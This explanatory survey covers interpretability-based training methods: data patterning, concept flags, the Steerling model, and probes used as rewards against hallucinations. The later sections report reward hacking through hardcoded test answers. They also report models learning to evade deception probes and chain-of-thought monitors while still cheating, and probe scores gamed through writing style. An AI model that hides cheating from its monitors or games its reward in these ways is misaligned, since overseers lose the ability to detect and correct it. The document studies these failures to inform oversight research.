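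The method depends on susceptibilities, which measure how an internal quantity φ responds to a training example. For instance, φ could be how much the loss rises when only one attention head's parameters vary. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes as the example is given more weight in the data. This average is over many parameter settings near the trained ones, and settings that fit the data better count for more.

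Researchers can estimate a susceptibility without retraining. They let the weights wander around their trained values and repeatedly record φ, the loss ℓ on the example, and the average loss L on all the data:

susceptibility = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Giving an example more weight favours nearby settings that predict it well, where ℓ is low. If φ tends to be high in those settings, the covariance is negative, so the susceptibility is positive and φ should rise.

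The matrix χ contains the susceptibility of every quantity to every example. If dh is a small change in the data weights and dμ is the resulting change in the averages,

dμ = χ dh

Suppose a researcher tracks two internal quantities, A and B, and can add or remove two kinds of text.

| | Repeated phrases | Word endings |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | 2 | 1 |
| Effect on B | 1 | 1 |

To raise A by 0.1 without changing B, the researcher changes the amount of repeated phrases by x and the amount of word endings by y, where 2x + y = 0.1 and x + y = 0. This gives x = 0.1 and y = −0.1, so the new mix has more repeated phrases and fewer word endings. Adding 0.05 of repeated phrases alone would also raise A by 0.1, but it would raise B by 0.05.

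Real datasets have far more examples than measured quantities, so many changes in the mix would reach the same target. Wang and Murfet choose the smallest, using a generalised inverse written χ†:

dh = χ† dμ

The answer can still be too large to trust, because the formula holds only for small changes. If the effects on A were 1 and 1, and those on B were 1 and 1.1, the same target would require x = 1.1 and y = −1. A and B respond so similarly that moving only one of them takes a change eleven times as large.

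### The induction circuit and the brackets

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", the circuit finds the earlier "the" and predicts "cat". Their language model had two layers, 16 heads and 3 million parameters. They measured each head's susceptibility to a large sample of tokens and found the pattern in the data most closely tied to the circuit. Then they retrained the model, giving different weight in training to the tokens that fit this pattern.

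With a weight of 0, the circuit almost never formed. With weights of 2 and 4, it formed earlier than usual, and at 4 the models often had three induction heads, while ordinary models had one or two. This confirms the prediction, but the test was fairly easy, since anyone who knows what the circuit does could have guessed that repeated phrases encourage it. Suppressing the circuit also changed how the heads responded to numbers and word fragments, and every reweighted model had a higher loss on the original data than the ordinary one.

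In the bracket-matching task, a small transformer must decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, as in "(())". The training data leaves out badly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the two counts are equal. Testing the model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned.

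The quantities to control here are the complexities of the two solutions, counting and nesting. Wang and Murfet measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the nearby weight settings work almost as well. In the theory they use, a learner favours the less complex of two solutions with the same loss. It is still a hypothesis that gradient descent does the same. To encourage nesting, a researcher would add examples that raise the complexity of counting relative to nesting.

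The susceptibilities picked out two kinds of example. "Almost nested" strings, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, should make nesting more complex. "Almost equal" strings, whose counts differ by two, should make counting more complex. Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on each version of the data and tested them on the omitted strings, where a model that checks nesting would score 1 and one that counts would score 0.

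| Training data | Average score on omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the models in the predicted direction, and with extra "almost nested" strings all 100 models learned to count. But the "almost equal" strings worked for a different reason than predicted. They made both solutions less complex, and nesting happened to benefit more. Wang and Murfet suspect that the change was too large for the linear formula, which is plausible because they had removed about two-thirds of the original incorrect strings to make room for the new ones.

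### Patterning a reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) later applied patterning to a practical problem in *Patterning in Practice*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model that, like many others, favoured long, heavily formatted answers. They used the RM-Bench test, in which the better answer is more elaborate than the worse one in the Easy part and less elaborate in the Hard part. They set a target of higher loss on Easy and lower loss on Hard, computed a weight for every preference pair, and retrained the model.

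Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed. The model relied less on style, but it didn't become better at judging answers. A more detailed target, with separate losses for each subject, raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the score on a different benchmark by 4.3 points.

As a side effect, the first target had made the model worse at judging harmless requests that it should have favoured answering. Wang and colleagues used the weights to trace this to a small class of training pairs, and confirmed the cause by leaving those pairs out. The same weights reduced the bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, so a developer might not need to repeat the measurement for each model.

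However, the quantities in this study were benchmark losses. The study shows that the reweighting works on a large model, but the evidence that patterning can choose a circuit or an algorithm still comes from very small models.

### Installing concept flags

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) chose in advance where a model would represent certain concepts. They fine-tuned Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model, and reserved 16 of its 3,072 residual stream dimensions as flags for dogs, cats, animals, food and programming.

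In the first stage of training, they wrote the correct values into the flags at every layer. A flag for dogs gives away something about the text to come, so a model that reads it can predict that text better. In the second stage, they stopped supplying the values and added a penalty:

loss = prediction loss + λ × average (flag value − correct value)²

The strength λ increased during training, so the model gradually had to set the flags itself. The first stage resembles preventative steering, which leaves the model without the trait, but Ye and Cui then train the model to take over from the outside source.

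The finished model used the flags when it wrote. When asked for a funny story with the animal flag forced on and the dog flag forced off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With the flags for programming, animals and dogs all on, it wrote about a dog learning to code. The evidence for this control consists of example stories like these.

Ye and Cui also checked whether the model kept copies of the concepts outside the flags. Probes on the other 3,056 dimensions identified the five concepts with an average accuracy of 71.9%, compared with 82.3% for probes on the whole residual stream of the original model. For finance, which had no flag, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The model had therefore moved some of the information into the flags, but much of it remained elsewhere.

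The 16 flags raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better, only slightly, from 11.04 to 11.16 on a standard text collection. With 128 reserved dimensions it rose to 12.22, so using this approach for thousands of concepts would make predictions substantially worse.

### Building concepts into the architecture

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, was trained with more than 33,000 labelled concepts in place from the start. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a block of text instead of always predicting the next one.

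Just before the output layer, a concept module rewrites the model's internal vector as a sum:

vector = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each known concept has its own direction, which the module multiplies by the concept's activity at that token. The output layer is linear, so the score for every possible word splits exactly into contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the remainder. If a sports concept contributes 2.0 to the score for "goal", the unknown concepts 0.5 and the remainder 0.3, the total is 2.8. Switching off the sports concept at this point would reduce it to 0.8.

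One part of the training loss compares the activity of the known concepts with labels on the text. Other parts push the unknown concepts to represent what the known ones miss. The researchers also randomly drop the remainder during training so that the model doesn't depend on it. Early on, they often replace the predicted concepts with the correct labels, which makes it harder for the model to encode other information in them.

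The exact sum doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the output would be correct, but a person reading the label would misunderstand it. The sum also doesn't show how the layers below the module computed whether a concept was present.

Steerling scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the concepts and how much from the smaller training run. The company's tests of models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computation, are better evidence. The module reduced performance slightly, the loss didn't grow with scale, and the company's own measures of interpretability improved.

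Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling as allowing "closed-loop intervention", but they use the term differently from McGrath. They mean that a user examines an output, finds the concept responsible for it and turns that concept up or down in the finished model.

### Which methods have feedback

| Method | What researchers measure | What they set in advance | Largest test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
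| Gradient routing | Usually nothing inside the model; Jin and colleagues count which experts each text uses | Labels, masks and the reserved weights | 5 billion parameters from scratch, 35 billion in an existing model | 5–6% more computation for Shilov and colleagues |
| Patterning | How internal quantities or benchmark losses respond to each example | The target and the data weights | 3 million parameters for internal structure, 9 billion for benchmark losses | About 500 times the original training run for the induction circuit |
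| Concept flags | Flag values at every layer | Five concepts, their positions and labels | 3.8 billion parameters | About 1% higher perplexity |
| Steerling | Activity of the labelled concepts | The concept list and labels for over a trillion tokens | 8 billion parameters | 4% of the parameters, plus the labelling |

Gradient routing and patterning, as used so far, are feedforward. The masks in gradient routing follow fixed labels, and the data weights in patterning come from measurements made before the new run begins. Wang and Murfet hope to develop an online form of patterning that would repeat the measurements during training and adjust the data as structures appear. This would be close to the loop McGrath has in mind, if they can make the computation manageable. To reduce it, they suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities and intervening only in the short periods when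 a structure is forming.

Concept flags and Steerling use feedback from inside the model. At every training step, the loss compares an internal value with a label, and the weight update reduces the difference. But this loop only controls whether the model marks a concept correctly. If the training data included a flattering customer-service reply, the loop would train a flattery flag to switch on, while the prediction loss would still teach the model to flatter. A developer could hold the flag at zero in the finished model, but any copy of the concept outside the flag could still influence the answer.

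## Using internal signals as rewards: hallucinations and a robot policy

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer a model writes. A short program can score arithmetic or code with very little computation, but checking a biography takes a person or a language model that can search the web, and training needs millions of scores. A probe could supply them using far fewer resources if the model's activations contain the information needed. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested this on hallucinations, the false claims that language models state as fact. The researchers, including McGrath, all work at Goodfire. In an accompanying article, also titled *Features as Rewards*, the company calls this its first concrete demonstration of intentional design.

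### From web searches to probes

The researchers gave Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google with 12 billion parameters, about 21,000 prompts that ask for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma wrote four answers to each prompt. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then listed the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and checked each one twice on the web. The researchers kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. Of almost five million claims, 65.5% were supported, 22.9% were unsupported and 11.6% were undecided. The paper counts an unsupported claim as a hallucination.

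Gemma then had to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim. In one answer, it had cited a nonexistent 1984 book by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Gemma could correct this by writing that Valiant published the work as research papers, or retract it by writing only that it doesn't recognise the book. Gemini graded 14.7% of the corrections and 69.4% of the retractions as successful.

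Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on these labels. The probes are small attention networks, more complex than the single-direction probes in most of the earlier experiments. One marks where a claim begins and ends, another estimates whether the claim is false, and the other two grade corrections and retractions.

On held-out claims, the probe for false claims reached an AUC of 0.94, which means it scored a random false claim above a random true one 94% of the time. It did less well on live text, where it used the first probe's boundaries and a fixed threshold. There, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, and it flagged 56% of all the false claims.

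Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might make an error that its activations already reveal. The model also writes fiction, so it may not treat a question as a request for strict accuracy. Earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, or the computations that check a fact may have little influence on the ones that write it.

These are conjectures, but one comparison supports the idea that the activations contain information the model doesn't use in its answers. The researchers had the untrained Gemma write 256 corrections or retractions for each claim the probes had flagged. When the reward probes selected the best attempt, it resolved the error 34% of the time. When Gemma selected the best attempt by grading its own attempts from 1 to 10, the rate was 22%, not far above the 17% for a single attempt without selection.

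### Rewarding corrections

In each training step, Gemma answers new prompts and the probes flag doubtful claims. Gemma then writes 32 attempts to address each flagged claim, and a frozen copy of the model checks the text of each attempt. An unreadable attempt gets a reward of −0.2, and one that is vague or doesn't do what it was meant to do gets 0. Otherwise, the reward for a correction is the probe's estimate of the probability that it succeeded, clipped to the range 0.1 to 0.95. Retractions are easier than corrections, so the researchers multiply the reward for a retraction by 0.65.

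Training compares the attempts at the same claim. If four attempts earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, and the differences from it are +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Leaving out some details of the algorithm, each attempt changes the weights in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × gradient of log p(attempt)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the text of the attempt. The first two attempts therefore become more likely and the last two less likely.

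A model trained this way could slide into retracting everything, because a retraction needs no new fact. To prevent this, the researchers subtract a number λ from the probe's score for each retraction and adjust it as training proceeds:

next λ = λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

This is integral action, with a setpoint of 40% retractions. If 70% of the attempts are retractions, λ rises by 0.06 at every step until retracting is rewarded less. The results fit this description. After 60 steps, the model successfully retracted 50% of the false claims the probes had caught and corrected only 3%. By step 96, the figures were 21% and 10%, and when training ended at step 360, they were 36% and 17%. The adjustment of λ is the clearest closed-loop control in the method, but its sensor is a language model that labels text, so it doesn't use interpretability.

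Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward for the first 300 steps would have cost at least $344,064. Computing their own rewards cost $3,818, about 90 times less. This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. At the same $35 per thousand searches and one search per request, those labels would have cost roughly $60,000. Including them would reduce the saving to about fivefold for a single run, though a developer could reuse the probes for many runs.

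### Where the 58% comes from

The headline result is a 58% fall in hallucinations on 999 new prompts. It describes the trained model together with its probes, which scan each answer as the model writes it. When they flag a claim, the model writes 32 attempts to deal with it and goes with the action that most of them take. The highest-scoring attempt of that kind goes into the answer, and the model continues from there. The paper's detailed results give these averages per answer:

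| Stage | False claims left | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Corrections inserted as the model writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| Resolved claims subtracted, wrongly disputed true claims added | 7.4 | 13% |

Inserting the corrections accounts for the largest share of the reduction in false claims. A model that corrects an early error is less likely to build on it, and corrections in the text may make the model more careful in general. Much of this effect doesn't depend on the training. Goodfire reports that inserting corrections from the original Gemma prevented about a quarter of the false claims.

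The last row shows the number of false claims that remain in the text but are followed by a successful correction or retraction, about 3.1 per answer. The model also disputed 0.9 true claims per answer after the probes wrongly flagged them.

Sampling 32 attempts per flagged claim instead of one adds very little to the total reduction. The detailed results imply a fall of about 57% with a single attempt. The extra attempts help more before training, when a typical attempt is worse.

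Training contributed more than the 10% in the table, because it also improved the corrections. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original Gemma reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so reinforcement learning added roughly 26 points before any extra sampling. Fine-tuning Gemma directly on the labelled corrections and retractions reduced hallucinations by 39% in a single run. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's own written grades as the reward, and the model hallucinated more afterwards. They didn't repeat that experiment with the final method because of its cost.

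### Effects on the rest of the model's answers

The 10% improvement came from the model making fewer false claims in its ordinary answers. This was a side effect, because training rewarded only the corrections and retractions. The researchers don't know the mechanism.

The model made fewer errors without saying much less. After training, it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before. With corrections inserted, the number fell 7% to 59.1, while false claims fell 45%. Gemini compared 999 pairs of ordinary answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, and preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

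Most benchmark scores moved by a point or less. The exception was MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where the score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The mathematics result is hard to interpret because the researchers measured 23.3% for the original model on a test where Google reports 83.8%. They suspect that differences in prompting and scoring explain the gap.

In about 3% of answers, a mistaken inserted correction derailed the rest of the answer. For example, when a user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model at one point wrote that it knew of no such case. It then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

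Training also made the model more likely to abandon true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. Before training, Gemma kept roughly 38% of these claims, and afterwards it kept almost none. The reward rules probably explain this, since they give positive rewards for corrections and retractions but none for keeping a claim. McGrath wants intentional design to catch this kind of unplanned effect, but the probes couldn't detect it because they graded individual corrections.

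Goodfire made all these measurements, and its evaluation used the same Gemini procedure that had labelled the probes' training data. A consistent error by Gemini would therefore raise both the reward and the reported success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against this.

### A sensor inside an older model

The reward probes never read the activations of the model in training. The researchers run each finished attempt through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and apply the probes to the copy's activations:

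score = probe(frozen copy's activations on the text)

The trained model's weights don't appear in this formula, so they can affect the score only by changing the text.

The alternative is to attach a probe to the model being trained and backpropagate through it. With a linear probe, the gradient of the score with respect to the activations is the probe's weight vector w. Training could then raise the score by pushing the activations along w, without changing the answer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this kind of evasion when the probe's weights stayed fixed, though refitting the probes throughout training largely prevented it.

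Goodfire's method treats the score as a constant, so backpropagation runs through the probability of the text, as in the update above, and not through the probe. Goodfire presents this as an application of McGrath's principle of not fighting backprop, because the model learns through the usual objective with none of its gradient blocked.

The frozen copy weakens the comparison with closed-loop control, because the sensor reads the trained model's text through an older model's internals and doesn't measure what the trained model is computing. A model that retracts a citation because it has become better at recognising its own inventions gets the same score as one that has learned to retract anything it has to check, provided they write the same sentence in the same context. The trained Gemma's response to false alarms suggests that it learned some of the second behaviour.

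The frozen Gemma and its probes serve as a reward model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that the researchers trained only the small probes. The feedback in this closed loop is the quality of the corrections as text. McGrath's essay proposed measuring which features each update strengthens, but this method doesn't.

An advantage of using the frozen Gemma as the sensor is that its representations can't drift the way the representation of the background did in the bird experiment by Fel and colleagues. But the trained model's text can become unlike the text the probes learned from, and the probes may then misjudge it.

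Prasad and colleagues separately checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. If they didn't, the finished system would have to run two models. The researchers used the probes to choose among 32 attempts, running them on the frozen copy's activations in one test and the trained model's in the other. The chosen attempts resolved 55% of the caught claims in both cases.

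This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding. A single attempt from the trained model, without the probes, already resolved 52%, so a partly damaged probe might have produced nearly the same result. The probes that detect false claims also kept working. Without inserted corrections, they caught about 61% of the trained model's false claims, compared with 62% for the original model. Training had never rewarded the model for avoiding detection, so it put little pressure on the model to evade these probes.

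### A robot that scored higher and did no better

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports a case where a higher internal score brought no benefit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. The paper studies Octo-Base, a network that controls a robot arm, in a simulator. A sparse autoencoder trained on the network's activations had features that tracked the task and its current phase. In a small pilot, some features were also associated with success.

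They then built a reward from these features. At each stage of a task, the program generated several short sequences of movements and the robot carried out the one with the highest reward. These sequences had much higher rewards than sequences chosen at random, but the robot didn't succeed more often.

| How the program chose the robot's movements | Tasks completed, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Octo's normal procedure | 4 |
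| The researchers' own sampling procedure | 3 |
| Highest sparse autoencoder reward | 1 |
| Highest reward from random features | 1 |
| At random | 1 |

With only four attempts per method, a gap of three successes to one or larger would occur about a quarter of the time even if the sampling procedure and the feature reward were equally good. The reward brought no visible benefit, but the experiment is too small to show that it did harm.

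Octo's weights stayed fixed, so its representations can't have shifted in ways the sparse autoencoder would miss, and using a frozen copy would have made no difference. The likely problem is that the features correlate with success but don't cause it. For example, a feature might respond when the gripper closes around an object, which happens in most successful attempts. Choosing movements that maximize the feature's activation might then make the gripper close too early.

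Features can influence a robot's movements without being a good guide to success. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, by Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, reports that steering features in other robot-control networks affected the robots' behaviour. A developer can also use such features only for diagnosis. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a method that detects failures by reading the features, without trying to increase their activations.

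### An accurate probe that made a poor reward

A Stanford student project shows the same problem in more detail. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 97, 11 and 46 and the target is 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. A program can check any answer exactly, so the researchers could compare the probe's output with the true result throughout training.

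They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, with the exact checker as the reward. Then they fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of the model's written reasoning, just before its answer. The probe's AUC was 0.98. Choosing the best of 16 attempts by probe score raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

They then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward. As in Goodfire's method, the score came from a separate copy of the model and entered training as a plain number. But they replaced this copy with the latest version of the model at every round instead of keeping it fixed.

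| Training step | Average probe score | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 53% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

Nothing looked wrong for the first 30 steps, but then the model learned to raise the score without solving more puzzles. A second run started from a model that hadn't yet trained with the checker. Its score also reached 0.99, while its accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

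Yeung and Ramaswamy traced the failure in the second run to writing style. In the data that trained the probe, attempts with phrases such as "let me" and "step by step" were more often correct, and the probe learned this association. They counted how many of seven such markers each attempt contained. At least three appeared in 15% of attempts from the model trained with the exact checker and in every attempt from the model trained on the probe's score, where the markers had almost no relation to correctness. On the puzzle above, the model trained on the probe's score announced a step-by-step analysis and answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

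Blocking backpropagation through the probe didn't prevent this, because the model raised the score by changing the text it wrote. A completely fixed copy might not have helped either, since a probe that associates a tidy style with correctness would keep rewarding that style.

The researchers also steered the model along the probe's direction before training on its score. If the direction controlled correctness, steering along it should have changed accuracy more than steering along random directions, but they found no clear difference at any strength. They concluded that the probe could detect correctness but that its direction did not control it. The test used only 97 attempts at each strength, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

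In the model trained on the probe's score, steering along the probe's direction gave accuracy 8 percentage points higher than steering along a random direction at one of the three strengths. Yeung and Ramaswamy take this as a sign that training gave the direction some control over the model. The gap is about eight answers and could easily be due to chance.

They prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the checker's:

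reward = checker's score × probe's score

The checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in a readable format. A stylish wrong answer with a probe score of 0.99 now gets a reward of 0.099, while a correct answer with a probe score of 0.5 gets 0.5. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the checker alone, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. The fix also needs an exact checker, but the main reason to use a probe as a reward is that most tasks don't have one.

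The project covered one type of puzzle, and the reward experiments used only the half-billion-parameter model. A probe on a model three times the size was almost as accurate, but the researchers didn't test it as a reward.

### Predicting success and producing it

A readout is predictive if a model's ordinary attempts succeed more often when the reading is higher. To be a good reward, it also has to be controlling, meaning that changing the model to raise the reading makes success more likely. A thermostat's thermometer is accurate in ordinary use, but holding a match under it raises the reading without warming the room.

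Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of puzzles. Half have a tidy layout, and 40 of those are correct. The other half are untidy, and 10 of those are correct. A probe that reads layout would help choose between attempts, because tidy ones succeed 80% of the time and untidy ones 20%. If training then makes every attempt tidy without changing the arithmetic, the probe will predict 80 correct answers, but there will still be 50.

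High accuracy on held-out data can't distinguish the two kinds of readout, because the held-out attempts come from the same ordinary behaviour. The Countdown probe made a bad reward even though its AUC was 0.98, higher than the 0.94 of Goodfire's detector of false claims. The two probes were used differently, since Goodfire took its rewards from separate probes that graded corrections, but the comparison shows that a high AUC guarantees little about how well a probe will work as a reward.

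Several differences might explain why Goodfire's reward worked. Goodfire trained its correction probe on nearly 490,000 graded corrections, most of them failures, so the training data included many examples of fluent but wrong text. Yeung and Ramaswamy note that their probe had no contrasting examples of tidy wrong answers and untidy right ones. Goodfire also gave no reward for vague text and penalised the model more heavily for moving away from an earlier version of itself. The models also differed greatly in size. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Prasad and colleagues accept that with more training their model might learn to fool the probes.

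In each experiment, an outside measurement showed whether the reward had worked. Goodfire used web searches, the robot researchers used completed tasks, and the Stanford students used exact arithmetic. Without the arithmetic check, the Countdown run would have looked like a great success, because its average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99.

*Learning from World Feedback* describes a similar failure in a system that plans movements with a learned model of its surroundings. Collisions rose from 26% to 34% when plans were penalised for the model's uncertainty about them, although the penalty should have made the system safer. The researchers replaced it with signals from outside the model, including the distance to the nearest obstacle. The *RLxF* workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, argues more generally for training on measured consequences in the world.

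For tasks that are expensive to check, Prasad and colleagues suggest running the checker only when the probe's prediction is uncertain. This would save money, but it wouldn't have caught the Countdown failure, because the probe gave wrong answers a very high probability of being correct. Checking a random sample would have caught it, because at step 60 the probe's scores implied that about 19 of every 20 answers were correct, when only about 8 were. In Goodfire's run, using Gemini to check a random 1% of the attempts would have cost about $3,400 in searches over the first 300 steps, slightly less than the company spent on computing the rewards.

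## Training against a deception probe, and the dispute it feeds

Goodfire began with hallucinations partly because a web search can show whether the training worked. Deception is harder to check, because the outputs of a model that deceives well look honest. A probe that detected deception would therefore be valuable as a reward, but a developer might not notice if the model learned to evade the probe and kept deceiving. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI tested such a probe on a task where they could tell cheating from honest work.

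### A coding task with the answer in view

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models to write short Python functions. Each model could see the test case that would score its function, so it could either solve the problem or write a function that just returned the expected answer. For example, if the test checks that a function adds 2 and 3, a function that always returns 5 will pass. This is hardcoding, a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. Earlier studies of whether models evade detectors had rewarded them directly for harmful output, but here the opportunity to cheat was part of an ordinary task.

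A deception probe read the activations for each answer, and its score lowered the reward. In outline:

reward = test score − α × deception score

α sets the strength of the penalty. A second penalty, called the KL penalty, has strength β and grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's.

Some models learned to defeat the detector and kept cheating, while others stayed honest. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review by a researcher at Aether, a group that studies how to monitor models, reports that raising either of the two penalties made honesty substantially more likely. With both penalties high enough, the honest models passed the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to cheat. This held for all four models in the study. In FAR.AI's summary, the researchers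 write that strong penalties "can yield" honest models, while in the ICML version they write that such penalties do so reliably.

A small calculation shows why the two penalties work better together. If training with a KL penalty runs to completion, the share of each kind of answer follows a known formula:

final share ∝ original share × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the original model solves problems honestly 90% of the time, cheats in a way the probe detects 9% of the time, and cheats undetected 1% of the time. An honest answer receives a reward of 0.8, because it is longer and the developer penalizes length. Cheating receives a reward of 1, minus α if the probe detects it.

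| KL penalty | Probe penalty | Honest | Caught cheating | Undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (β = 0.02) | None | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Weak (β = 0.02) | α = 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| Strong (β = 0.2) | None | 76.8% | 20.9% | 2.3% |
| Strong (β = 0.2) | α = 1 | 96.9% | 0.2% | 2.9% |

With a weak KL penalty, the probe penalty makes a model that cheated openly cheat undetected, the worst result in the table. With a strong KL penalty, honest work replaces nearly all of the cheating that the probe catches. These invented numbers illustrate how the same probe can help in one run and harm in another. They also depend on undetected cheating being rare at the start. If it were common, β would have to be much higher, and a very high β also stops the model from learning anything else.

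The quality of the probe matters too. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, McGrath took this as one of the main lessons of FAR.AI's study, since a poor probe puts much less pressure on the model to change its behaviour. If the probe in the example caught only half of the original cheating (5% of answers, with another 5% undetected), undetected cheating would end at 13.1% instead of 2.9% with both penalties strong.

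Accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a probe works, though. In *Steering RL Training*, another study described in the Aether review, a model solved programming problems and could access the function that graded it. A penalty from a probe with about 80% accuracy removed the reward hacking in every run. The probe did better than a monitor that was given the right answer but made to err 10% of the time. The researchers speculate that the probe detected early signs of hacking. They also saw signs of evasion in a minority of runs.

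### What the penalty can push on

Taufeeque and colleagues also proved that a probe penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning does not directly push the model to keep its text and change the activations behind it. In this kind of training, which includes Goodfire's hallucination training, the probe's score only scales how much each answer changes the weights, so backpropagation never runs through the probe. At any given step the model has a single set of weights, so a given answer to a given prompt produces one set of activations and one score. Training therefore compares different answers, never different ways of computing the same answer. McGrath said that FAR.AI also tried backpropagating through the probe, which does create that direct pressure, and that the attempt failed immediately.

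The proof doesn't rule out indirect effects. Every update changes weights that all answers share, so activations can shift as a side effect. If a writing style happens to have a low deception score, the penalty also makes that style more common.

Gupta and Jenner found some evidence of this in *RL-Obfuscation*, where they rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe missed. They didn't backpropagate through the probe either. When they ran the original and trained models on identical text, about 30% of the evasion remained, so the activations themselves must have changed. The Aether review points out that no honest answer could get a high reward in that experiment. In FAR.AI's task an honest solution was available, and in Goodfire's the model could always say that it didn't know. This difference is a plausible explanation for the different results, but it rests on comparing separate studies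 with different models and probes. A direct test would use one task and make the honest answers gradually harder to find.

### Probes that fail without a penalty

The study's most troubling result for probe users came from training in which no probe affected the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues penalized longer answers, which made hardcoding the best strategy, and the model learned to hardcode. They then tested general deception probes, which had been trained on other kinds of deception. According to the Aether review, the AUC of these probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a probe that scores below that tends to rate honest work as more deceptive than cheating.

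Adding a probe penalty didn't increase this drift. General probes refitted on the trained model also did badly, but a new probe trained on labelled examples of hardcoding had an AUC of 1.00. The activations still separated hardcoded answers from real solutions, but no longer along the direction that corresponded to deception in general.

A likely reason is that the model had come to represent hardcoding as acceptable. The share of its responses that endorsed the practice rose from 10–40% before training to 45–65% afterwards. If so, the general probes may have been working correctly. The developer wanted to detect cheating, but the probes measured whether the model represented its answer as deceptive, and after training it may no longer have represented cheating as a kind of deception.

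This kind of drift is harder to correct than the drift in the bird experiment by Fel and colleagues, who could keep measuring the background's direction because they had pictures that isolated it. To remeasure the direction for hardcoding, a developer needs labelled examples of hardcoding, and so must already know about the fault. But a general deception probe is attractive because it might detect faults nobody has thought of.

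Drift doesn't always happen. Goodfire's probes for false claims worked almost as well on the trained Gemma as on the original. The difference is probably due to what each kind of training taught. Goodfire rewarded its model for correcting false claims and did nothing to teach it that inventing facts was acceptable.

### The rule against training on a readout

FAR.AI's results bear on an argument Eliezer Yudkowsky made in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He concludes that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) treats the problem as a case of Goodhart's law.

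In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turned the argument into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on any technique used to inspect that process. Developers use these techniques to detect misbehavior, and he thinks training on them quickly makes them useless for that purpose.

His main evidence was a study by OpenAI. The researchers used one language model as a monitor to read another model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, and lowered the second model's reward when its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. A little of this training produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. With more training, the model cheated in ways the monitor no longer noticed. It cheated less than a model trained without the penalty, but still fairly often, and a developer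 who relied on the monitor would have believed the problem was solved.

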